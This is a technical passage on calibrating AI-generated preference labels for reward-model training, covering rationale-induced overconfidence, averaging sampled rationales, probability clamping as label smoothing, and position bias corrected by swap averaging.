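Greedy decoding causes a more persistent error. If the greedy rationale favors A, all thousand pairs receive a label of 0.98, and the reward model is trained toward a margin of 3.89 instead of 0.59. Collecting more data does not help, because every label errs in the same direction. This is the worst case, since it assumes identical pairs. In real data, small differences in wording could tip the greedy rationale toward A on one pair and toward B on the next, which would restore some of the averaging.

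Lee and colleagues used greedy decoding for their rationales by default. Bai and colleagues refer to chain-of-thought "samples", which suggests random sampling. They also report that the policy learned to give more extreme responses unless they clamped the labels to a range around 0.5. Noise that averages out should not have had this effect. Perhaps most of the labeler's rationales favored the same response even on close pairs, so that $\bar p$ was too extreme as well, or perhaps the reward model fitted individual labels too closely.

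### How much the spread shrinks

Wang and colleagues measured how reasoning changes the spread of a labeler's judgments. For each comparison, they placed the possible judgments on a scale from 0 to 1 and took the standard deviation of the labeler's distribution over them. When the labeler chooses between two responses, the standard deviation is 0.5 for a label of 0.5 and 0 for a label of 0 or 1. They generated one greedy rationale per prompt, so their figures measure the uncertainty left at the answer token but not the variation between rationales.

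The table shows their results for direct comparisons. Each cell gives the value without reasoning, then with it. The squared error is the mean squared distance between the label and the human judgment.

| Labeler and dataset | Standard deviation | Accuracy | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 0.065 → 0.002 | 90.5% → 88.6% | 0.077 → 0.094 |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 0.114 → 0.012 | 85.9% → 87.3% | 0.101 → 0.136 |
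| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 0.318 → 0.215 | 68.6% → 74.2% | 0.214 → 0.187 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 0.331 → 0.186 | 76.5% → 80.0% | 0.135 → 0.126 |

If every RewardBench pair had the same standard deviation, GPT-4o's average of 0.065 for direct answers would correspond to a probability of roughly 0.996 for the winner, and its average of 0.002 with reasoning to roughly 0.999996. The best-fitting margins would be 5.5 and 12.4. The same averages could also arise if 13% of labels were at 0.5 for direct answers and 0.4% with reasoning, with the rest at 0 or 1. Under either assumption, GPT-4o was already very confident when it answered directly, and reasoning removed nearly all of the remaining doubt. Llama-3.1-8B kept much more of its spread. Assuming equal standard deviations, its typical RewardBench label moved from 0.89 to 0.95.

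The second row of the table is the clearest evidence that reasoning can improve the verdict and worsen the probability. On MT-Bench, GPT-4o picked the winner more often with reasoning, but its labels were further from the average human judgment. However, accuracy covers only the 1,132 pairs on which the human judges were unanimous, while squared error covers all 1,814. An extreme label is furthest from the average human judgment when people disagree, so the contested pairs probably account for much of the increase in error.

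Reasoning improved both measures for Llama-3.1-8B. Without it, the model was poor at judging two responses at once, and the benefit of choosing the better response more often outweighed the harm from more extreme probabilities.

Reasoning did more harm when the labeler gave scores. Wang and colleagues tested four models that scored the responses either separately or together in one prompt, and compared the means of the models' score distributions. Accuracy was higher without reasoning in 30 of 40 cases. When the models scored responses separately on RewardBench, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy by an average of 6.5 percentage points using the mean score, but only 1.4 using the most likely score. The larger effect on the mean suggests that reasoning removed useful information from the rest of the distribution, since worse scores alone should have lowered accuracy about equally for both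 methods.

In direct comparisons, however, reasoning raised accuracy for every model except GPT-4o on RewardBench. The gains were largest for small models. Prometheus-2-7B, an open model trained to evaluate text, reached 75.4% on MT-Bench with reasoning and 33.4% without it. Because 33.4% is well below chance, trouble with the answer format may explain part of the gap. When the same model scored both responses in one prompt, it reached 80.9% without reasoning. Wang and colleagues suggest that writing two scores can serve as an intermediate reasoning step.

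The small spread that remains in a model's judgments after reasoning still carries some information about human disagreement. Wang and colleagues compared the spread of GPT-4o's judgments with the spread of human judgments on 961 MT-Bench pairs that had more than one human judge. The rank correlation was 0.27 without reasoning and 0.19 with it. A pair labeled 0.99 may therefore still be more contested than one labeled 0.9999, although both labels are far too extreme as probabilities.

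### Are the accuracy gains worth it?

Developers accept the loss of spread in the labels because they expect reasoning to produce better verdicts. Lee and colleagues measured the gain on 3,000 to 4,000 human comparisons per task. The table shows labeler agreement first without reasoning and then with it. Labeler agreement is the share of pairs on which the labeler and the human preferred the same response. The detailed prompts add rating instructions to the basic prompt.

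| Prompt | Summaries | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, no examples | 76.1% → 77.5% | 67.8% → 69.1% | 69.4% → 70.6% |
| Detailed, no examples | 77.4% → 78.0% | 67.6% → 67.8% | 70.1% → 70.1% |
| Detailed, one example | 76.2% → 77.4% | 67.6% → 67.4% | 71.5% → 69.9% |
| Detailed, two examples | 76.3% → 76.8% | 67.3% → 67.4% | 71.6% → 69.2% |

The gains are consistent for summaries but small everywhere. Each percentage has a standard error of 0.7 to 0.8 points at this sample size, though the differences are somewhat more reliable because both versions of each prompt were tested on the same pairs. For harmlessness, the task closest to constitutional AI, reasoning lowered agreement whenever the prompt included examples. The highest agreement on that task, 72.1%, came from the basic prompt with two examples and no reasoning, so a developer could have achieved it while keeping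 the soft label.

A simplified calculation shows how much agreement with people would have to rise to offset the overconfidence. Suppose a labeler that answers directly agrees with people on 76.1% of pairs and always assigns its preferred response a probability of 0.761, which is calibrated. With reasoning, it agrees on 77.5% of pairs but always assigns 0.98, and its Brier score worsens from 0.182 to 0.216. Agreement would have to reach 81.1% for the labels with reasoning to match the direct labels' Brier score. Real probabilities vary from pair to pair, but none of the gains in the table is close to the five points required here.

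Bai and colleagues saw a bigger improvement from reasoning, which significantly raised the accuracy of the larger models on their 438 comparisons. Many of these comparisons are subtle tests with a correct answer, so reasoning should help more than it does with summaries, where the difference may be a matter of taste. Their reasoning labeler had also gone through RLHF, so some of the improvement may have come from that.

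### Averaging several rationales

One remedy, suggested by the formula for $\bar p$, is to sample several rationales for each pair and average the resulting probabilities. With $n$ independent rationales, the variance of the label falls by a factor of $n$. In the invented example, the standard deviation of the label is 0.46 with one rationale, 0.20 with five and 0.11 with sixteen. Five rationales are often enough to show that a pair is close, but in 12% of cases all five favor the same side and the label is as extreme as it would be with one.

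Bai and colleagues tried using five rationales per comparison and found a small further gain in accuracy on the 438 comparisons. They recognized that soft labels from a reasoning labeler would require several rationales per pair, but they trained on labels from single rationales with clamped probabilities.

Lee and colleagues got the opposite result on summaries. Labels based on a single greedily decoded rationale agreed with human choices 78.0% of the time. Averaging over sixteen sampled rationales lowered agreement to 76.2% at a temperature of 0.3, 75.1% at 0.5, 74.0% at 0.7 and 72.8% at 1.0. Using four rationales instead of sixteen changed the results by at most 0.4 percentage points.

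They suspect that sampling produces worse rationales than greedy decoding, although they found no common pattern when they read the rationales. In one of their examples, a person's adopted kittens turn out to have a parasite, Giardia. The model prefers Summary 1 with greedy decoding, but when sampled at temperature 1.0 it prefers Summary 2 and credits it with mentioning Giardia, which only Summary 1 does.

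The experiment compared one greedy rationale with an average of several sampled ones, so it changed both the temperature and the number of rationales. Without results for a single sampled rationale at each temperature, we can't tell whether averaging helped or hurt. In the invented example, one sampled rationale favors A 65% of the time, while the average of sixteen favors A 89% of the time, counting ties as half. If people prefer A, averaging should raise agreement compared with a single rationale at the same temperature. The 72.8% may therefore be higher than one rationale at temperature 1.0 would have achieved. This would reconcile the two papers if Bai and colleagues compared their average with a single sampled rationale.

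However, the similar results for four and sixteen rationales are evidence against a large benefit from averaging. In the example, the average of four rationales favors A only 72% of the time, so averaging sixteen should help noticeably on pairs like that one. Either few pairs of summaries split the rationales so evenly, or the rationales sampled at high temperature tended to make the same mistakes.

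Agreement is the wrong measure for judging averaging, because it ignores the moderate probabilities that averaging is supposed to produce. A labeler that agrees with people on 78.0% of pairs and always gives its preferred response a probability of 0.98 has a Brier score of 0.212. A labeler that agrees on only 72.8% but always states a calibrated 0.728 has a better score, 0.198. The averaged labels might therefore have been better training targets despite their lower agreement. To test this, researchers would have to compare the labels with the votes of several people on each pair.

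Cost was once a serious obstacle to sampling many rationales. Lee and colleagues estimated that a GPT-4 label with one rationale in each of the two response orders cost $0.06 at 2023 prices, compared with $0.67 for a human label. Sixteen rationales in separate calls would have cost about $0.91 per pair, more than a human label. Lambert puts the 2026 price of a label from a capable model at under a cent, so sixteen would cost less than $0.16.

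### Models trained to reason

Many newer labelers are reasoning models, trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. Removing "think step by step" from the prompt does not switch off this reasoning. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, tested four reasoning models from late 2024 and early 2025 and found that such instructions made little difference to accuracy or calibration.

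Interfaces to closed reasoning models generally don't provide token probabilities, so research has concentrated on the confidence models state in their responses. After a rationale that favors A, the probability of the answer token "A" moves close to 1, but the model can still state a confidence of 70%. The evidence is mixed on whether longer reasoning makes these stated numbers too extreme.

Mei and colleagues varied the amount of reasoning for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini on five sets of questions. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8% and ECE fell by 5.5%. But on SimpleQA, which tests short factual answers, accuracy rose only slightly and ECE rose by much more. A plausible explanation is that further reasoning raises confidence in both cases, but it can only help solve the science problems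 and cannot supply a fact the model never learned.

The researchers also looked at questions that a model answered wrongly at every level of reasoning. From the lowest level to the highest, ECE on these questions rose by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 for Claude. Because accuracy on them is zero, ECE equals the average stated confidence, so the models grew more confident in answers that were still wrong. But this selection leaves out every question on which greater confidence was justified.

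In another experiment, Mei and colleagues gave a model's reasoning to a fresh copy of the same model and asked it to look for flaws before stating a new confidence. This reduced overconfidence in o3-mini and DeepSeek R1 but increased it in Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A developer could try the same with a labeler's rationale, but would need to check the effect on the model used as the labeler.

Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, found a more uniformly negative result. They took statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, in which scientists mark their confidence in a finding as low, medium, high or very high. They hid the markings and asked language models to guess them. As they gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a larger reasoning budget, it increasingly overestimated the scientists' confidence. Even with the budget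 that worked best, it guessed only 45.0% of the markings correctly, about the same as the 44.0% for GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model.

In the climate task, "overconfidence" means overrating how sure the experts are, whereas Mei and colleagues measured models' confidence in their own answers. Neither study tested preference labels. The climate task resembles the population target in one respect, since the model has to predict a group's judgment instead of finding a correct answer.

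Direct evidence from preference labeling is scarce, and it suggests that reasoning improves calibration. Li and colleagues got a lower ECE from Gemma-2-9B when it reasoned first, but they also changed how they read the label. If the pattern in Mei and colleagues' results carries over, longer reasoning should help calibration on pairs with a checkable difference, such as an error in a proof. It should hurt calibration most on pairs where people disagree about taste or values, because the labeler becomes more confident even though there is no correct answer to find.

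## Clamping label probabilities

Averaging over many rationales is one way to soften the near-certain labels of a reasoning labeler. Bai and colleagues chose a cheaper one. They generated a single rationale per pair and forced the resulting probability into a fixed range, an operation known as clamping or clipping. For a range from $c$ to $1-c$, the clamped label is

$$p_c = \min\bigl(\max(p,\,c),\,1-c\bigr).$$

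With $c = 0.4$, a label of 0.98 becomes 0.6 and a label of 0.02 becomes 0.4, while a label of 0.55 stays as it is.

Bai and colleagues found that clamping their chain-of-thought label probabilities to 20–80% slightly improved results, and that clamping to 40–60% improved them further. They used the 40–60% range for the paper's main results. Without a clamp, they write, the trained models "would learn to output more extreme responses".

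"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" gives no scores for the three settings, so we know how they ranked but not how large the differences were. The ranking appears in a list of qualitative observations, along with the remark that soft labels beat hard ones. The paper also doesn't define "extreme". It mentions no range narrower than 40–60%, so an even tighter clamp might have worked better.

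### What the clamp does to the training target

Clamping changes both the margin that minimizes a label's loss, $m^* = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, and the gradient that moves the margin toward it, $\sigma(m) - p$. The table applies these formulas from the first section. Each cell gives $m^*$, then the gradient at $m = 0$.

| Original label | No clamp | 20–80% | 40–60% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (hard label) | no finite margin, −0.50 | 1.39, −0.30 | 0.41, −0.10 |
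| 0.98 | 3.89, −0.48 | 1.39, −0.30 | 0.41, −0.10 |
| 0.7 | 0.85, −0.20 | 0.85, −0.20 | 0.41, −0.10 |
| 0.55 | 0.20, −0.05 | 0.20, −0.05 | 0.20, −0.05 |

Under the 40–60% clamp, an extreme label starts with a fifth of the gradient of a hard label, and the margin that minimizes its loss is about a tenth of the 3.89 for a label of 0.98. The clamped label also reduces margins that are already larger than this. For example, a reward model with a margin of 2 between the two responses gives the winner a probability of 0.88. A hard label would still increase that margin, with a gradient of −0.12, but a label of 0.6 decreases it, with a gradient of +0.28.

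Clamping also limits how much the reward model's loss can fall on each pair. At a margin of zero, the loss is 0.693 for any label. With a hard label it can fall toward zero, but with a label clamped to 0.6 it can only fall to 0.673, a reduction of at most 0.020.

### The same thing as label smoothing

Label smoothing is an older technique that replaces a hard label $y$ with a softer one. With two possible answers and a smoothing rate $\varepsilon$, the new label is

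$$y_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)\,y + \varepsilon\,(1-y) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)\,y.$$

At $\varepsilon = 0.4$ this gives 0.6 for the winner and 0.4 for the loser. The 40–60% clamp gives the same values to every label outside its range, so the two operations are practically the same when nearly all labels are extreme. Since the training loss is linear in the label, the expected gradient also equals that of a dataset of hard labels with a random 40% of the verdicts flipped. The 20–80% clamp corresponds to flipping 20%.

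Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, write the smoothed loss in another useful form. If $m$ is the margin of the preferred response over the other one, then

$$L = -\log\sigma(m) + \varepsilon\,m.$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for a hard label, and the second is a penalty proportional to the margin. Bai and colleagues' clamp adds a penalty of 0.4 per unit of margin.

The equivalence shows that a clamped label carries little information about the strength of a preference. Labels of 0.65, 0.9 and 0.9999 all become 0.6, and only labels already between 0.4 and 0.6 keep their value. Smoothing the labeler's own probability, by putting $p$ in place of $y$ in the formula above, would preserve the order. At the same rate, 0.65 becomes 0.53 and 0.9 becomes 0.58. Clamping loses little with a reasoning labeler, whose labels contain so little information about strength to begin with. But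 if a labeler answers directly and gives moderate, fairly well-calibrated probabilities, clamping would discard the information that makes soft labels useful.

Clamped labels can still carry some information about preference strength across similar pairs. Suppose the labeler samples its rationales, a fraction $q$ of them favor A, and all its labels are extreme before clamping. The average clamped label is then $0.4 + 0.2q$. In the earlier example, 65% of the rationales favored A, so the average is 0.53 and the best margin is 0.12, compared with 0.59 without the clamp. If every rationale favors A, the best margin is 0.41. A reward model that sees many similar pairs can therefore still learn that some kinds of comparison are closer than others, though the margins are much smaller. With greedy rationales, the labeler may give the same verdict on all the similar pairs, which would remove this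 information too.

The clamp turned nearly hard labels into an almost constant 0.6 for the winner, and the results still improved. Some of the advantage of soft labels over hard ones may therefore have come from less extreme targets rather than from calibration.

### A labeler that is right 90% of the time

The clamp takes almost no computation, requires no human judgments, and limits the damage from a confident error. Suppose a labeler picks the response that people prefer in 90% of pairs and always gives its choice a probability of 0.98. A large reward model that fits individual labels closely could learn a margin of 3.89 in the wrong direction on the other 10%. With the 40–60% clamp, the margin that minimizes the loss on those pairs is only 0.41 in the wrong direction.

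The clamp limits how far any label can move a margin, but it does not help the reward model distinguish correct labels from wrong ones. At a margin of zero, it weakens both by the same factor, so the nine correct labels still outweigh the one error by nine to one.

*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) offers another reason to limit the margins of clear pairs. It reports that when a reward model was trained only on the pairs with the strongest preferences, the training loss quickly fell to zero and the model learned superficial patterns in the data. Clamping keeps the loss from falling below 0.673, but the model could still learn superficial patterns.

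The price is underconfidence. The next table compares four labels for the same labeler. Only 0.9 is calibrated.

| Label for the chosen response | Best margin | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 (no clamp) | 3.89 | 0.08 | 0.096 |
| 0.9 (calibrated) | 2.20 | 0 | 0.090 |
| 0.8 (20–80%) | 1.39 | 0.10 | 0.100 |
| 0.6 (40–60%) | 0.41 | 0.30 | 0.180 |

By both measures, this labeler's probabilities are considerably worse with the 40–60% clamp than without it. The clamp also makes clear cases look like near-ties. In the wifi example, a response that gives working instructions for the break-in should lose to a refusal by a wide margin, while a blunt refusal should perhaps lose to a polite one by a narrow margin. If the labeler assigns high probability to both verdicts, the clamp gives both pairs a label of 0.6. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024)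 argues that soft labels may align models better than binary ones because they reflect finer differences between responses.

Of two constant labels, the one closer to the labeler's accuracy has the better Brier score. A label of 0.6 therefore scores better than 0.98 when the labeler is right less than 79% of the time, the midpoint of the two. Of the three settings, the 20–80% clamp scores best for accuracies between 70% and 89%, and the 40–60% clamp scores best only below 70%. Lee and colleagues' labelers agreed with people on about 78% of summary pairs and about 70% of harmlessness pairs, which would favor the 20–80% clamp for summaries and leave the two clamps about even for harmlessness.

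The tighter clamp may have worked better for Bai and colleagues because their training pairs were hard to label. Their models reached well over 90% accuracy on the older, easier 221 of their 438 test comparisons. But the responses in each training pair were probably more alike, because one model wrote both and had already learned from revised, less harmful answers. If the labeler agreed with people on fewer than 70% of these pairs, calibration alone could explain the result. Alternatively, smaller rewards may have improved reinforcement learning even though the labels were underconfident. Bai and colleagues did not measure accuracy on the training pairs, so their results do not show which explanation is correct.

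Huang, Sharma and Mao (2024), in *Enhancing Language Model Alignment*, provide a theoretical argument for some underconfidence. A single hard label is a noisy estimate of the true preference probability $q$. Smoothing reduces the noise in its gradient but introduces a bias toward 0.5. At a rate of 0.5, there is no noise left and nothing to learn. They prove that the rate with the lowest expected squared error in the gradient of a single pair is

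$$\varepsilon^* = 2q(1-q).$$

For $q = 0.9$ this gives 0.18, close to the 20–80% clamp. A rate of 0.4 corresponds to $q \approx 0.72$, so the 40–60% clamp is optimal in this sense only for fairly contested pairs. Both rates are probably too high for real training, because noise averages out over thousands of pairs but bias does not. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is hard to extend to larger batches, and they estimate the rate from the data during training.

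A developer with a few hundred human judgments could use them to measure the labeler's accuracy on training pairs, then cap the label probabilities at that accuracy. Another option is temperature scaling, which preserves the order of the probabilities.

### Clamped AI labels next to human labels

Bai and colleagues describe clamping only for the chain-of-thought labels, which suggests that the human labels in their mixed dataset stayed hard. If so, clamping should have changed the balance between the dataset's 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and its 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. They do not discuss this effect, and the following calculation is an inference from the loss function.

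If every AI label is extreme and training uses each comparison once with equal weight, the gradient sizes at the start, when all margins are zero, add up as follows.

| Treatment of AI labels | Total for AI labels | Total for human labels | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label of 0.98, no clamp | 87,759 | 67,648 | 56% |
| Clamped to 20–80% | 54,849 | 67,648 | 45% |
| Clamped to 40–60% | 18,283 | 67,648 | 21% |

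The AI comparisons make up 57% of the data but, with the tighter clamp, contribute only 21% of the initial gradient to the reward model. Disagreement among crowdworkers would cancel some of the gradient from the human comparisons and narrow the gap. The two datasets also cover different kinds of prompts, so they affect each other only through shared weights and features.

The imbalance continues later in training. If crowdworkers split 85 to 15 on a pair, their hard labels correspond to a margin of 1.73, while a clamped AI label never corresponds to more than 0.41. Suppose one response is better than another by 1.73 for helpfulness and worse by 0.41 for harmlessness. If the differences add, it scores 1.32 higher overall, however serious the harm. Unclamped chain-of-thought labels would tend to cause the opposite error. Counting every clamped comparison five times would restore the initial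 gradient of a hard label but leave the best margin at 0.41.

Bai and colleagues' results show no sign of a large shift toward helpfulness. The policy trained with clamped chain-of-thought labels seemed slightly less helpful and slightly more harmless than the one trained with unclamped labels from direct answers. But the labeler and the use of reasoning also differed, so this is weak evidence against the effect. A cleaner test would keep the AI verdicts fixed, vary only the clamp, and measure helpfulness and harmlessness separately.

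### Later pipelines

Clamping AI labels seems to have remained uncommon. In Anthropic's follow-up, *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) had a pretrained labeler answer directly and used its normalized probabilities as targets. They don't mention clamping when they describe the labeling procedure. That makes sense if clamping was meant to correct overconfidence in labelers that reason before answering, since this one didn't.

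*Reverse Constitutional AI* (Fang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports results for several clamping ranges, though for a different operation. Its pipeline inverts the constitutional objective to produce harmful text for safety testing. The study used an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model as both policy and reward model, and compared no clamp with ranges of 20–80%, 30–70% and 40–60%. The tightest range worked best, raising the coherence of the policy's responses from 2.82 without a clamp to 3.24 on a five-point scale, and a diversity score from 3.83 to 5.46. Without the clamp, the policy tended to repeat a few themes that the reward model scored highly.

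These results are in the same direction as Bai and colleagues', but Fang and colleagues clamped the reward model's predicted probability inside the loss and left the label hard. With an ordinary clamp function, a pair at zero margin still has the full gradient of −0.50. The gradient vanishes once the predicted probability passes 0.6, so the pair stops increasing the margin at 0.41 but does not reduce larger margins. It also vanishes when the probability is below 0.4, so a pair the reward model ranks clearly wrong receives no correction, whereas a clamped label would correct that pair more strongly than any other. The larger version of Llama 3 that ranked the training pairs also judged the policy's responses, so the scores may partly reflect that model's preferences.

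Researchers have tested label smoothing more widely, usually at much lower rates. Wang, Gan and colleagues trained reward models that read both responses and predict the letter of the better one. They chose a rate of 0.1, which turns a hard label into 0.9, and found that higher rates reduced accuracy on data like the training set and on RewardBench. For their 8-billion-parameter baseline, this smoothing raised RewardBench accuracy from 80.0% to 80.7% but lowered average accuracy on a test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness from 80.3% to 79.5%.

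The trained policy benefited more. GPT-4 compared its responses with those of a reference system, and they won 6.75% of the time after reinforcement learning against the baseline reward model and 8.82% with smoothing. Wang, Gan and colleagues chose their smoothing rate by the accuracy of the reward model, while Bai and colleagues chose their clamp by the behavior of the policy. This may partly explain why Wang and Gan's group stopped at 0.1 and Bai's went to the equivalent of 0.4.

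## Averaging over both orders of the responses

Clamping lowers the confidence of every extreme label, whether or not that confidence was justified. Labeling each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, can reveal some of the labels that deserve less confidence. It does this by exposing position bias, a labeler's tendency to prefer a response because of where it appears in the prompt. If a labeler picks A when A comes first and B when B comes first, its choice depends more on the order of the responses than on their content.

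### Measurements of position bias

The standard test for position bias is to label a pair, swap the responses, label it again, and count how often the labeler picks the same position both times. Lee and colleagues ran this test on pairs of summaries with three sizes of PaLM 2, all of which reasoned before answering.

| Labeler | Same position both times | Position favored in those cases | Labeler agreement |
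|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2 L (large) | 18% | first, in 94% | 78.0% |
| PaLM 2 S (small) | 21% | second, in 91% | 73.8% |
| PaLM 2 XS (extra small) | 56% | second, in 99% | 62.7% |

Random guessing would also select the same position in both orders on half of all pairs, but it would select the first and second positions equally often. These lopsided splits therefore show a real effect of position.

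Position bias can also be measured as the distance between 50% and the share of verdicts for the first position. Converted to this measure, the bias of the three PaLM 2 models is 0.08, 0.09 and 0.27. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports values for 21 judges on MT-Bench, ranging from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Reasoning models and frontier models had less bias than small and cheap ones, but some bias remained.

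The evidence for the newest models is mixed. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found no position bias in any of the five 2026 language models it tested as judges, and concludes that the bias "has almost disappeared" from such judges. *BayesJudge* (2026) found a strong bias in one recent small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Among the pairs of summaries that the paper counted as biased, the model chose whichever summary came second in both orders for 794 pairs, and whichever came first for one pair. The corresponding counts were 68 and 38 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and 273 and 27 for the older GPT-4o-mini.

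GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite bias in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), where the response shown first won the majority of repeated judgments on 21 of 29 questions. The sample is small, but the reversal suggests that the direction of the bias depends on the task or the prompt as well as the model. For GPT-4.1-mini, position had a significant effect on 24 of the 29 questions when each was tested separately, but the first response won on 17 of the 29, which is compatible with no overall bias. Effects in opposite directions can cancel in the total, so a developer should count how often verdicts flip on individual pairs as well as measure the overall share of first-position verdicts.

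The bias is also strongest when the two responses are close in quality, according to earlier experiments cited in the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026). Such pairs are probably common in constitutional AI.

### How swap averaging works

Lee and colleagues dealt with the bias by labeling every pair in both orders and averaging the two results. Suppose the labeler sees A first and gives the first position a probability of 0.92. The reading for A is 0.92. The developer then puts B first and asks again, and the labeler gives the first position 0.82. That number now belongs to B, so the reading for A is 1 − 0.82 = 0.18. If $u$ is the first-position probability with A first and $v$ the first-position probability with B first, the label is

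$$p = \frac{u + (1 - v)}{2},$$

which here gives 0.55.

Without the relabeling step, the developer would average 0.92 and 0.82 and get 0.87, which mostly measures the labeler's bias toward the first position. The mistake is easy to make because both numbers are probabilities of the same token, such as "1" or "(A)".

The answer tokens should keep the same positions in both orders, so that "(A)" always means the response shown first. A labeler may favor a letter as well as a position, and swapping the responses under fixed letters cancels both effects. If each response keeps its letter when the order changes, averaging does not remove a preference for the letter "A".

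Swap averaging takes two labeler calls per pair. If the labeler writes a rationale, it has to write a separate one for each order, because "Summary 2" refers to a different response after the swap.

### Position bias as a constant in the log-odds

A simple model, which does not come from any of these papers, shows what the averaging does to the size of a label. Let $d$ be the log-odds for A that the labeler would give if order had no effect, and let $b$ be a constant that it adds to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. After relabeling, the two readings for A are

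$$p_{AB} = \sigma(d+b), \qquad p_{BA} = \sigma(d-b).$$

With $d = 0.5$ and $b = 2$, the probabilities for the two orders are 0.92 and 0.18, as in the example above, and their average is 0.55. Averaging the log-odds instead gives $\frac{(d+b)+(d-b)}{2} = d$, so the bias cancels exactly, and $d$ converts back to a probability of 0.62. The best-fitting margin is 0.50 for a label of 0.62 but only 0.21 for a label of 0.55.

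The average probability and the average log-odds always favor the same response. The average probability exceeds 0.5 when $p_{AB} > 1 - p_{BA}$, which is equivalent to the two log-odds having a positive sum. Labeler agreement therefore cannot show which average is better. The averages differ only in how strongly they favor that response. When the two readings differ, the average probability is closer to 0.5 than the probability given by the average log-odds, unless both are exactly 0.5.

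Averaging log-odds makes sense if the labeler answers directly, has sensible probabilities apart from the bias, and shifts by about the same amount in both orders. It works badly with extreme readings. If one order gives 0.9999 and the other 0.10, averaging the log-odds gives a probability of 0.97, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.55. The difference between 0.999 and 0.9999 means little in an overconfident labeler, but it moves the log-odds by 2.3. A reading of exactly 0 or 1, which a hard verdict or a truncated list of tokens can produce, makes the log-odds infinite. For labelers that reason before answering, averaging the probabilities is safer.

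If the bias varies from pair to pair, averaging the log-odds still removes it, as long as it is the same in both orders of any one pair. Averaging the probabilities instead pulls the label closer to 0.5 as the bias grows. With $d = 0.5$, the average probability is 0.62 for a pair with no bias, 0.55 for a bias of 2 and 0.51 for a bias of 4, so equally strong preferences would get different margins. The damage may be modest in practice, since the bias tends to be largest on close pairs, whose labels should be near 0.5 anyway.

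Averaging log-odds loses its advantage if the bias differs between the two orders of the same pair. Suppose the correct probability that A is better is 0.62, and the bias toward the first response is 2 in log-odds when A comes first and 1 when B does. Averaging the log-odds gives 1.0, or a probability of 0.73, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.65, which is closer to the correct value.

Half the difference between the two log-odds gives an estimate of $b$, here (2.5 − (−1.5)) / 2 = 2. A developer could estimate the bias on a sample of pairs and then subtract it from single readings on the rest, which would save almost half the calls. BayesJudge likewise fits one bias constant per judge. But the opposite results for GPT-4o-mini suggest that a constant fitted on one task may not hold on another, and subtracting 2 from the log-odds of an unbiased reading would introduce a bias of −2.

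### Pairs whose verdict flips

When labels are near-certain, the choice between the two averages hardly matters for pairs where the labeler's preference flips with the order. If a reasoning labeler gives A a probability of 0.98 in one order and 0.02 in the other, both averages are 0.5. This label produces no gradient when the reward model scores the two responses equally, so the pair hardly trains the model. If training on other pairs has already produced a margin between the two responses, the label pulls that margin back toward zero.

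Averaging over both orders restores some of the uncertainty that a labeler loses when it reasons, but only where its preference depends on the order of the responses. If the labeler gives a response 0.98 in both orders, the averaged label is still 0.98, even if people are divided over which response is better.

The PaLM 2 figures give a rough estimate of how much averaging helps. Suppose the large model assigns 0.98 to its choice in every call, and its choice matches the human's half the time on the 18% of pairs that flip. Its overall agreement of 78.0% then implies 84% agreement on the other pairs. With one call per pair, the ECE would be 0.20 and the Brier score 0.212. Averaging both orders would reduce them to 0.11 and 0.170. Also giving the stable pairs a calibrated 0.84 would reduce them to 0 and 0.154. On these assumptions, averaging removes a little under half of the calibration error.

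Under the same assumption about flipping pairs, the small model would agree with people on 80% of its stable pairs and the extra-small model on 79%. The 15-point gap between the largest and smallest models would shrink to 5 points. This supports Lee and colleagues' suggestion that position bias is one reason smaller labelers agree less with people.

Stable verdicts can be much less reliable than a label of 0.98 implies. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) tested four judges on JudgeBench, a benchmark with a reference verdict for each pair. When their verdicts did not flip, the judges matched the reference in only 60% to 69% of cases. Labels of 0.60 to 0.69 would correspond to margins of 0.41 to 0.80, compared with 3.89 for a label of 0.98.

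On pairs where swapping the responses flipped the judge's verdict, the verdict from one order matched the reference in 47% to 51% of cases. A single verdict on such a pair was therefore about as accurate as a coin toss, and 0.5 was a reasonable label if the verdict was all the developer had. These figures do not show that swapping the responses makes a judge less accurate. When the judge picks opposite winners in the two orders, exactly one verdict is right, so the accuracies of the two orders must add up to 100%.

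### Averaging before or after clamping

A developer who uses both swap averaging and clamping has to decide which to do first. Suppose the two readings for A are 0.98 and 0.45. Averaging first gives 0.715, which the 40–60% clamp reduces to 0.6. Clamping first changes the readings to 0.6 and 0.45, which average to 0.525. The best-fitting margin is 0.41 with averaging first and 0.10 with clamping first.

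Averaging first gives this pair the same label as a pair with 0.98 in both orders, even though this pair's verdict flipped when the order changed. Clamping first gives the two pairs different labels because it limits how far one overconfident reading can outweigh the other, but it also discards the difference between a confident reading and a hesitant one. For readings of 0.98 and 0.10, averaging first gives 0.54, a slight preference for A, while clamping first gives 0.5.

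Clamping before averaging therefore seems better if the labeler's extreme probabilities carry no information about strength, and averaging first seems better if they carry some. Label smoothing gives the same result before or after averaging, because it is linear in the label. At a smoothing rate of 0.4, for example, readings of 0.98 and 0.45 give 0.543 either way. Temperature scaling also gives the same result before or after averaging if the average is of log-odds, but not if it is of probabilities.

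### Combining probabilities or combining verdicts

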